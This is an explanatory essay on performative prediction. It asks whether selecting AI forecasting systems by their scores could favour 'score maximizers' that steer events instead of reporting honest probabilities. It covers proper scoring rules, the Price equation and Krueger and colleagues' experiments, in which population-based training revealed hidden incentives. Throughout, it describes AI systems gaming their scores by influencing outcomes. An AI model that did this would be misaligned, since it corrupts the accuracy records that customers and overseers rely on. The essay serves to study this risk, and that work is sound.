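# Can selection among forecasting systems produce score maximizers?

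## How are forecasts scored, and how can they change events?

A forecasting system is a model, sometimes with search tools and prompts added, that gives probabilities for future events, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts its interest rate in March. Once the date has passed, anyone can score the system by comparing its probabilities with what happened. Developers train systems on these scores, leaderboards rank systems by them, and customers can use them to choose between systems.

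The usual scoring rules date from the 1950s and assume that a forecast does not affect the event it predicts. Public forecasts of bank failures, elections and epidemics can affect those events, and a system may then earn a better score by changing an event than by describing it. Does selecting systems by their score favour the ones that influence events? Could it even produce score maximizers, which are systems that choose their outputs for their expected score, including any score they gain by influencing outcomes?

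### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its best possible value is zero, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. A forecaster who gives a probability of 1 to an event that does not happen gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

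Both are proper scoring rules, which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the event. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability of the event and f the forecast. The expected loss is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

= (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only at f = q. The second is the variance of the event, which measures how unpredictable it is: 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for an event with probability 0.9, and zero for a certainty. If the forecast can't change q, it can't change the second term either, so the forecaster's best option is to report q. (The logarithmic score gives the same answer, because the slope of q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f) is zero only at f = q.) *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*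 (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the same split and notes that McCarthy explicitly stated the assumption that forecasts don't influence events in 1956.

Current forecasting models are trained on these formulas. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, uses the negative Brier score as its main reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 past questions under five different proper rules. Training on the Brier score lowered the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on questions it had not seen, which suggests that a difference of about 0.02 between forecasters is large.

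### Forecasts that change their event

A prediction is called performative if it affects the thing it predicts. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term in 2020 from philosophy, where it describes utterances such as "I promise", because saying the words makes the promise (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

A performative forecast can be self-fulfilling. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Other forecasts are self-defeating. A warning of a large epidemic can lead people to keep their distance, which keeps the epidemic smaller. In the model of *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts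 on epidemic dynamics*, a population that responded to a forecast had a lower infection peak than one that responded to current infection levels.

Outcome influence is any effect of a forecast, or of the forecaster's other actions, on the event or on the record used to settle it. For example, a forecaster who persuades an official to publish a different statistic has influenced the outcome. Most of the theory, though, is only about the effects of the published forecast.

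When publishing a forecast can change the event, the definition of accuracy has to include the forecast's own effect. A forecast that is correct after this effect is counted is called a fixed point. For example, 0.6 is a fixed point if publishing it makes the probability 0.6. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a fixed point always exists if the response to forecasts is continuous. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents Simon's argument as a graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A continuous curve from the left side of this square to the right must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, and each point where it does is a fixed point.

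If an event's probability jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe policy makers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without distancing it always happens. An outbreak is therefore certain after any forecast up to 0.5 and impossible after any higher one, so no forecast is correct. In other cases there are several fixed points, which are forecasts that equal the probability they produce. For the bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues choose a response curve with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three are accurate forecasts, but their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even a forecaster who never misreports has a reason to avoid 0.6.

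### A worked example

Suppose an event has probability 0.5, and publishing a forecast f moves that probability three quarters of the way towards f, to 0.75f + 0.125. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of response drift. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is 0.5.

| Published forecast | Probability after publication | Expected Brier loss | Expected loss had the event stayed at 0.5 |
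|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Forecasting 0.5 is accurate and has an expected loss of 0.25. Forecasting 0.9 moves the event's probability to 0.8, which reduces the variance to 0.16 and adds an error term of 0.01, for a total of 0.17. Forecasting 1 has an expected loss of 0.125, half that of the accurate forecast, although the event fails to happen one time in eight. An inaccurate forecast gets the best score because it makes the event more predictable.

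A forecast of 0 scores just as well by pushing the event's probability down to 0.125, so the score doesn't favor the event over its opposite. The expected loss is 0.25 − 0.5(f − 0.5)², which is highest at f = 0.5, so the honest forecast scores worst. The logarithmic score also favors a forecast away from 0.5, but a less extreme one, because a forecast of 1 now risks an infinite penalty. The best forecast is about 0.945, which moves the event's probability to about 0.83, or its mirror image, 0.055.

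Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers a forecaster's loss by fitting the world as it is, from steering, which lowers it by changing the world. If the event's probability stayed at 0.5, the forecast of 0.9 would have an expected loss of 0.41, which is 0.16 more than an honest forecast would have. Moving the probability then lowers the loss by 0.24, for a net gain of 0.08, about four times the improvement Turtel and colleagues got from training.

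A gain that large requires very strong influence. If an event that starts at 0.5 drifts a fraction α of the way towards the forecast f, instead of three quarters, the expected loss becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2α)(f − 0.5)², so misreporting helps only when α is above one half. But a starting probability of 0.5 is a special case. Chan proves that for any other probability strictly between 0 and 1, even slight drift means the honest forecast is not the best one under any strictly proper rule. (A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only optimum when forecasts don't influence events.) Slight drift improves the score very little, though. If an event starts at 0.6 and drifts a quarter of the way, the best forecast is 0.65, and it lowers the expected Brier loss by about 0.001. It is unclear whether influence in real forecasting is closer to the strong case or the slight one. Kehrenberg and colleagues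 know of no work that has mapped a real-world response by deploying different models and recording what followed.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that proper scoring rules do not, in general, reward accurate forecasts when forecasts affect events. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response has that probability as its only fixed point but gives another forecast a better expected score. In their model, if smooth responses are drawn at random under mild conditions, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. In the Brier formula, this happens because the error term near an accurate forecast grows with the square of a small misreport, while the variance term usually changes in proportion to it. A small enough misreport in the right direction therefore improves the expected score.

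A different scoring rule helps only in part. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules for yes-or-no events that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, given a known limit on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. These rules are impractical because the stakes differ enormously from one probability to another, and no proper rule can give the same guarantee with three or more outcomes. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error term (f − q)², which removes the reward for making the event more predictable. But the scorer must then estimate that term from several outcomes under the same forecast, which is impossible for a one-time event such as an election.

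### Incentive, training and selection

This shows that an incentive exists, but not that any system responds to it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms that help separate these questions. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

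Two processes might respond to forecasting systems' scores. Training adjusts the parameters of one system. Deployment-level selection means choosing, funding, copying or dropping finished systems according to their measured record.

Ordinary training does not respond to the incentive, because it uses questions whose answers are already on record. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, the model reads only information from before a cutoff date and writes eight forecasts for each question. Each forecast earns a reward based on the recorded outcome, and the update makes forecasts that beat the group's average more likely. One question asks whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian goods before March 2026, and nothing the model writes in training can change the answer. Only the last column of the table therefore applies in training. There, a forecast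 of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast of 0.5, so training pushes the forecast towards 0.5. In *Future-as-Label*, an earlier paper from the same group, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe the outcomes as independent of the model and acknowledge that they did not evaluate feedback loops in deployment.

A model trained this way may still understand that forecasts influence events. Treutlein and Hudson argue in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that historical data can give a model a good understanding of the world without teaching it to influence events, since trying to do so cannot improve its score on data it cannot affect.

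The same holds when the past data contain the effects of the system's own earlier forecasts. Suppose a system forecasts 0.9, which moves the event's probability to 0.8, and the developers retrain on the results. The new version forecasts 0.8, which moves the probability to 0.725. The next version forecasts 0.725, and later forecasts keep falling towards 0.5. Each version fits the outcomes that followed the previous version's forecasts, so the process leads to the fixed point rather than to the forecast with the best score.

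The protection comes more from training on questions that are already settled than from the learning method. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods behind these forecasters, would favour the best-scoring forecast over the accurate one if the outcomes depended on the forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that situation. At 20:00 each day, its system collects questions due to resolve the next day and stores the agents' forecasts. It looks up the answers the following evening and then updates the model. The forecasts precede the outcomes but have little room to influence them, because nobody acts on the stored forecasts and the questions concern events such as whether the day's high in Dallas will be 84–85°F.

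Selection instead acts on a finished system's total score, which combines the effects of learning and steering. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts on many events like the one in the example, using a version that always forecasts 0.5 for one season and a version that always forecasts 0.9 for the next. If readers react to both as the example assumes, the first version scores about 0.25 and the second about 0.17, so a developer who keeps the version with the better record will keep the second. No training step rewarded that version for influencing events, and it need not be aiming for a good score. It may just be overconfident. In a backtest, which uses past events whose outcomes are already fixed, the second version would have scored 0.41 against the first's 0.25, and the developer would have kept the first.

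## What is the selection argument?

The developer who kept the version that always forecasts 0.9 unintentionally selected for influence. The selection argument generalises from this case. If people choose forecasting systems by their record, and the forecasts can affect the events they predict, influential systems will spread. The argument has six premises.

1. Influencing an event can improve a forecaster's score.
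2. The candidate systems differ in how much they influence events.
3. Selectors see scores from events that the forecasts could have affected.
4. Selectors reward a good score without asking how the system earned it.
5. The winners' successors inherit their influence.
6. Influence affects scores enough to matter beside differences in luck and skill.

A selector is anyone who chooses between finished systems, such as a developer deciding which version to keep or a customer deciding whose forecasts to buy. A successor is any system that exists because an earlier one did well, such as an exact copy, a retrained version or a competitor's imitation.

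The weak conclusion is that forecasters become more common if their outputs happen to influence events in ways that improve their scores. This conclusion needs all six premises, but it doesn't matter why a system is influential. It may be overconfident or have many readers, for example.

The strong conclusion, that score maximizers become more common, requires the premises to hold for the narrower trait of being a score maximizer. Some candidates must already be score maximizers. They must outscore systems that influence events by accident, or selectors will have no reason to prefer them. Their successors must also inherit their way of choosing forecasts, not just a habit such as overconfidence.

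Score maximizers have the advantage when some events respond to forecasts and others don't. Suppose every event starts at a probability of 0.5. Half the events move three quarters of the way towards the forecast, as in the earlier example, and half don't move at all. An overconfident system that always forecasts 0.9 has expected Brier losses of 0.17 on the first half and 0.41 on the second, for an average of 0.29. An honest system that always forecasts 0.5 does better, with a loss of 0.25. The overconfident system would beat it only if more than two thirds of events responded this strongly. A score maximizer that knows which events respond can forecast 1 on those and 0.5 on the rest, for an average loss of about 0.19. Selection would then remove the overconfident system and keep the score maximizer.

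It is unclear whether the candidates would include any score maximizers. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a system that learns to answer questions from historical data. No forecast in the data affects its own outcome, so honest reporting and score maximization do equally well in training. The two policies behave differently in deployment. In the bank run with three accurate forecasts, for example, a score maximizer would avoid the one with the worst expected score, while an honest reporter would have no preference among them. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting, because it is simpler. Both policies need the probabilities, but a score maximizer also needs a further calculation that does not improve its score in training. This argument is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

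### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument appears in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story that the AI researcher Abram Demski published in 2019. The characters argue about whether a machine built to make accurate predictions will make self-fulfilling prophecies, and whether it will push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a forum post, quotes a passage about a cluster of connections in the machine that thinks strategically. The cluster sometimes manipulates the machine's outputs for other purposes, but it survives because it is useful overall: "You generate useful information, and therefore, the learning algorithm keeps you around." Here selection acts on parts of one system during learning, not on finished systems, but in both cases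 whatever scores well enough is kept, along with its other behaviour.

Readers of the story then discussed which methods would favour systems that influence the events they forecast. One argued that training on fixed historical data would not, but that trying random changes until something works would if the scores came from live events. This reader expected such a method to find self-fulfilling forecasts, but the Brier formula implies that it would more often find the forecast with the best score, which usually isn't quite accurate. Another reader suggested building many strategies and choosing at random among the top 5% by past performance. No strategy's forecast would then be certain to be published, so a strategy that relied on self-fulfilling prophecies would often be wrong.

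The real cases in the forum post show that influence can also hurt a forecaster's score. In the summer of 2014, a forecast that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. In 2016, days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the FBI had reopened its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that expecting Clinton to win was a factor in his decision to tell Congress. A comment under the post gives an opposite case, in which traders' prices moved towards the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options after economists published it. Selection by score would favour influence like the formula's and work against influence like the Ebola forecast's.

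*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the idea to AI systems in general. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and people will adopt some more widely than others. He also argues that competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that might otherwise keep harmful traits from spreading.

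Hendrycks makes two points that apply directly to forecasting. First, later systems can resemble earlier ones without being copies of them. Developers can pass on a trait by reusing an architecture or a dataset, or by imitating a rival, as Microsoft did when it based its Edge browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Second, a system can spread because it appears useful, whether or not it is. A forecaster that earned its record by influencing outcomes is an example if its customers wanted foresight.

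Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Hendrycks compares them to the liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it. Evolutionary pressure can make such a creature behave as though it were trying to maximize its reproduction. For forecasters, a conclusion about behaviour alone is the weak conclusion, and reaching the strong one requires a further inference from behaviour to aims.

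Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, brings selection into the theory of performative prediction. Hudson asks how a model could come to exploit its influence when no gradient runs through the effect of its forecasts on outcomes, and gives four ways:

- The model searches over possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent favour influence. Hudson's examples are economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many learners in parallel and repeatedly replace the worst with copies of the best.
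- A model that learned only from historical data generalises this way once it knows that it can influence outcomes.
- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Hudson cites the experiments of Krueger and colleagues for population-based training and Hendrycks's paper for economic competition. Selection can only spread traits that some candidates already have, but search or generalisation could produce the first score maximizers, which selection could then spread.

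### The argument as an equation

The Price equation, named after the evolutionary theorist George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One comes from selection, and the other from differences between parents and their offspring. Let z be a forecaster's influence and w the number of successors it leaves. Let Δz be the average influence of those successors minus the forecaster's own. If E is the average over the original forecasters and w̄ is the average of w, then

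change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

In the derivation of Price's equation, each forecaster leaves w successors with an average influence of z + Δz, so the new average influence is E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, turns the first term into (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, whose numerator is the covariance of w and z. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term selection and the other term transmission.

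Suppose ten of 100 equally skilled forecasters influence outcomes in a way that improves their scores. These ten have z = 1 and the others have z = 0. Each forecaster answers separate questions, and luck doesn't affect the scores. (If they answered the same questions, making an event more predictable could also help rivals. Hudson's main theorem uses this effect to remove the incentive.) A developer keeps the 20 with the highest scores and makes five copies of each.

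All ten influencers reach the top 20 and leave 50 successors between them, so their share rises from 10% to 50%. In the equation, w̄ is 1, E(wz) is 0.5 and z̄ is 0.1, so the selection term is 0.4. The transmission term is zero because the copies are exact. It becomes negative if the developer's retraining removes the trait from some copies.

| Influencers' copies that lose the trait | Selection term | Transmission term | Influencers' new share |
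|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| Half | 0.40 | −0.25 | 25% |
| All | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0% |

If the developer repeats the process and half the copies lose the trait each time, the influencers' share rises from 25% to 50% in the next round and stays there, because they fill all 20 winning places but only half of their 100 copies keep the trait. When influencers are rare, selection multiplies their number by five, so retraining stops them from spreading only if it removes the trait from at least 80% of their copies.

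Writing the covariance as a slope times a variance shows where the premises enter. The variance measures how much the forecasters differ in influence. The slope measures how many more successors a forecaster leaves for each unit of influence. In the example, influencers leave 5 successors each and the others leave 0.56 on average, so the slope is 4.44. Multiplying this by the variance, 0.09, gives the selection term of 0.4.

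| Premise | Where it enters the equation |
|---|---|
| Influence can improve a score | Slope: positive only if influence helps |
| Candidates differ in influence | Variance: zero if all are alike |
| Scores come from events the forecasts could affect | Slope: the benefit of influence disappears in a backtest |
| Selectors don't ask how a system earned its score | Slope: falls if they penalise influence |
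| Successors inherit influence | Transmission term: negative if they lose it |
| Influence matters beside luck and skill | Slope: close to zero if other differences decide who wins |

Suppose the ten influencers are overconfident systems and the developer uses a backtest. None of them reaches the top 20, so the selection term is −0.1 and their share falls to zero in one round.

The equation holds for every population because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so it doesn't show that any premise is true. Gardner reports that critics have likened it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals than the opponent. Gardner replies that the equation defines selection, and that predicting what a population will do takes a more detailed model. For the same reason, meeting Lewontin's conditions shows that selection will occur, but not how strong it will be or whether transmission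 will outweigh it.

When the example includes luck and differences in skill, the influencers' share of the top places depends heavily on the size of their advantage. Suppose luck and skill make the forecasters' average scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, about the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training. With an advantage of 0.08, as in the first section's example of strong influence, influencers would still take about half of the top 20 places. With an advantage of 0.001, as in that section's example of slight drift, their expected share would rise from 10% to about 10.6%.

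Chance or retraining could easily erase a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If the developer chose 20 winners at random, the influencers' share would typically rise or fall by about 6 points. Retraining would cancel the expected gain if it removed the trait from about 6% of the influencers' copies, whereas in the example without noise it would have to remove the trait from 80%. Slight influence could still accumulate over many rounds, but only if the population were large and successors almost always inherited the trait.

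Luck can also produce an impressive record without any influence or skill. A comment under the forum post describes an old stock-tip scam. The sender tells half of a group that a stock will rise and the other half that it will fall, drops everyone who received the wrong prediction, and repeats. If the sender starts with 1,024 people, one will see ten correct predictions in a row. Selectors who compare many systems on few questions can likewise mistake luck for skill. To separate selection from luck, Gardner recommends defining w as a forecaster's expected number of successors rather than the actual number.

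### Which premises are most open to challenge?

Inheritance is the weakest premise if the influence comes from the model itself. Retraining each winner on settled questions works against the trait, because it pushes overconfident forecasts back towards honest ones. A simulation in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that this kind of pressure can outweigh selection. It modelled 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, selection favoured complexity because singers with complex songs attracted more learners. But the learners forgot details and filled the gaps with something simpler, and the songs became simpler over the generations.

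Nettle found almost the same decline when learners preferred simple songs, and again when they chose their teachers at random but simplified what they learned. So a trend alone doesn't show that selection caused it. If forecasting systems became more influential over the next few years, it might just be because more people were reading forecasts.

Transmission can also strengthen a trait. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing models, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. A forecaster that learned from live outcomes could become more influential during use and pass that change on to later models, which would make the transmission term positive.

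In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that inheritance among AI systems will be close enough for natural selection to work as it does in nature. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, and they borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. But borrowing could also help influence spread if competitors copy the features that made the top system influential. Some influence also doesn't depend on the model. If a company replaces its forecasting model but keeps its name and readers, the new model's forecasts can affect events as much as the old one's did. The inheritance premise is therefore more plausible if selectors choose between forecasting services than if they choose between sets of parameters.

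Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the idea that selectors reward success blindly. They compare AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders choose traits they want, such as docility. Developers and customers can also look ahead and reject systems with harmful traits, so even fierce competition need not favour selfishness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise notes that people will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing resources. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

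This objection is weaker for forecasting than for AI in general. A breeder can see that a dog is aggressive, but a customer comparing two Brier scores can't see whether either system changed the events it was predicting. So even though people choose which systems to reward, they can still reward influence over events if they look only at the score.

In the simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief affects the model's test score and has a separate value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. When score and value were unrelated, the expected share of beliefs that raised the score but did harm started at 25%, and selection increased it to about 35%. When score and value matched perfectly, there were no such beliefs. Stronger selection mostly changed how fast the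 population settled and had little effect on where it ended up. The simulation assumes that some beliefs score well while doing harm, so it doesn't measure how common such beliefs are in real systems. For forecasters, the equivalent question is how closely a system's score tracks the accuracy it would have without influence.

The selection argument assumes that selectors see scores from events the forecasts could have affected. This is false for backtests and unpublished forecasts, but it can be true for a public record on live questions if people who can change the outcome read the forecasts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. It lists replacing models based on their performance after deployment among the pressures that could become more relevant.

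## Can selection bring out influence that training does not reward?

In small simulations, selection can bring out influence that training does not reward. Krueger and colleagues gave simple learners a way to make their future tasks easier by doing slightly worse in the present. The learners almost never used it under ordinary training, but they often did once the experimenters added a step that copied the best performers. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had already raised the problem.

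Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a news site's recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, but it can also do so by changing its data, driving away readers who are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

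Krueger and colleagues' main claim is that changing the training procedure can reveal an incentive that was hidden from the learner, even if the score stays the same. This is hard to test because a learner that ignores an incentive may be too weak to find it. They therefore built two tasks so simple that they expected learners to act on any revealed incentive.

### Two small tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Otherwise its variance is σ².

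The second number has variance 1, so a prediction of f has an expected squared error of 1 + f². Predicting just above 0.5 instead of zero therefore adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. This lowers the total over the two steps if σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, a learner that always predicts zero for both numbers has an expected loss of 2 per step, while one that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number has an expected loss of about 1.25.

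Gradient training doesn't find this strategy, because each update depends only on the difference between the current prediction and the current number. On average, the updates move the prediction back towards zero. If the loss is the sum of the two squared errors and the learning rate is 0.01, each update shrinks the prediction by 2% on average, so a prediction of 0.6 drops below 0.5 in about ten steps.

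The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The learner's policy is a single number, its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it by policy gradient to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test, because a learner trained to maximise only the current reward has no incentive to change its future data.

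### Adding selection

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, with each learner in its own copy of the task. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the procedure ranks the learners by their performance on the last step alone. It replaces the parameters and learning rates of the worst 20% with those of the best 20%, and then changes every learner's learning rate slightly at random.

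The learners passed both tests without selection but often failed with it. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and several intervals between rounds of selection, and found more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection produced cooperation only if the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner for selection to copy. If each learner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with the profitable behaviour, the chance of having at least one such learner would be about 1% in a population of 10, 10% in a population of 100 and 63% in a population of 1,000.

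Shorter intervals allow more rounds of copying and leave gradient training less time to remove the behaviour between rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability p earns p/2 − 1/2 per step on average, so ranking by reward favours high p. But each gradient update pushes p down, because cooperating lowers the immediate reward.

Selection worked even though single-step scores are noisy. In the prediction task with σ² = 1, a learner that exploits the loophole would beat one that does not on only about two steps in three, assuming they draw separate random numbers. Repeated copying can turn that modest advantage into a large change in the population.

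### Why a one-step ranking rewards a later benefit

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is a longer time horizon. A ranking at the end of a long interval can reward behaviour that produced benefits within the interval. This can't be the whole explanation, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step.

The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it starts from. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move, so it tends to start from the better row of the reward table. That starting position improves cooperators' ranking, even though their current move lowers their score.

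Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that have fixed moves and no gradient training. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. After every step, a copy of the best learner replaces the worst and starts from the worst learner's previous move. The table continues their example until the population settles.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | Replacement after the step |
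|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 remains a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 remains a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
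| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 remains a cooperator |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No change |

Defecting earns one good score followed by bad ones, so it never spreads beyond two learners. But a single cooperator in a population of defectors would earn −1 on its first move, the worst score, and selection would remove it before it could benefit. With copying after every step, selection in this example can preserve cooperation but can't introduce it. Krueger and colleagues started their real experiments with more variety, drawing the initial policies at random in a way that made about 14% of learners cooperate more than three quarters of the time.

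A forecasting service may also have an audience, won by its earlier forecasts, that acts on what it publishes. Its score on this week's questions then partly reflects that audience's actions, so a customer who ranks services on one week of results could reward influence that a service built up over years.

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effects of copying and a longer horizon. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner that maximised total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that a longer horizon is enough to produce cooperation without copying.

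The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that followed it. The learner gave no weight to future rewards and chose the action with the higher estimate, except for the 10% of the time when it acted at random. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its moves mostly gets −0.5 after defecting and 0 after cooperating, so its estimate for cooperation can be as high as its estimate for defection.

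In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its value estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result depended on starting the learner with cooperation as the previous move and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. So Q-learning, like selection, can reveal a hidden incentive, but the effect was fragile.

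### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested selection in a simulation closer to a real product. The simulated site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. After a user sees the top article, users of that type become more interested in its topic. They also return more or less often, depending on how much the topic already interested them.

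The recommender therefore changes its audience even without selection. To measure what selection adds, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without selection, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

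Faster learning alone could speed up these changes, so it is more useful to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, selection led to more change in both users and interests than ordinary training when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was lower. Krueger and colleagues infer that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive. The threshold may also partly reflect the stage of the simulation, because an audience of one type is easier to predict and high accuracy therefore tends to come after much of the change. Either way, the 60% threshold is specific to this simulation and should not be used to estimate how accurate real forecasters must be before they start to influence events.

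The result also depended on the simulation starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than users' interests did. In the main runs, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests, although the two rates measure different things.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to hide the incentive again. This method moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next step for the rival that takes its place, and so lowers its own rank.

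Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both small tests. It also kept the Q-learner from ever settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a population that small, a learner soon returns to an environment it has already changed.

In the recommender simulation, context swapping combined with selection had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift. Without selection, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies start with the same users but drift apart, so what works in one may not work in another. Forecasting has the same difficulty, since an audience for economic forecasts may respond very differently from an audience for election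 forecasts.

Context swapping also targets only benefits that arrive at a later step. A published forecast of a bank run can change the event it is scored on, so the forecaster gets the benefit before anyone can move it to another question. Swapping could still stop a forecaster from exploiting an audience or situation that its earlier forecasts created.

### Selection among language-model agents

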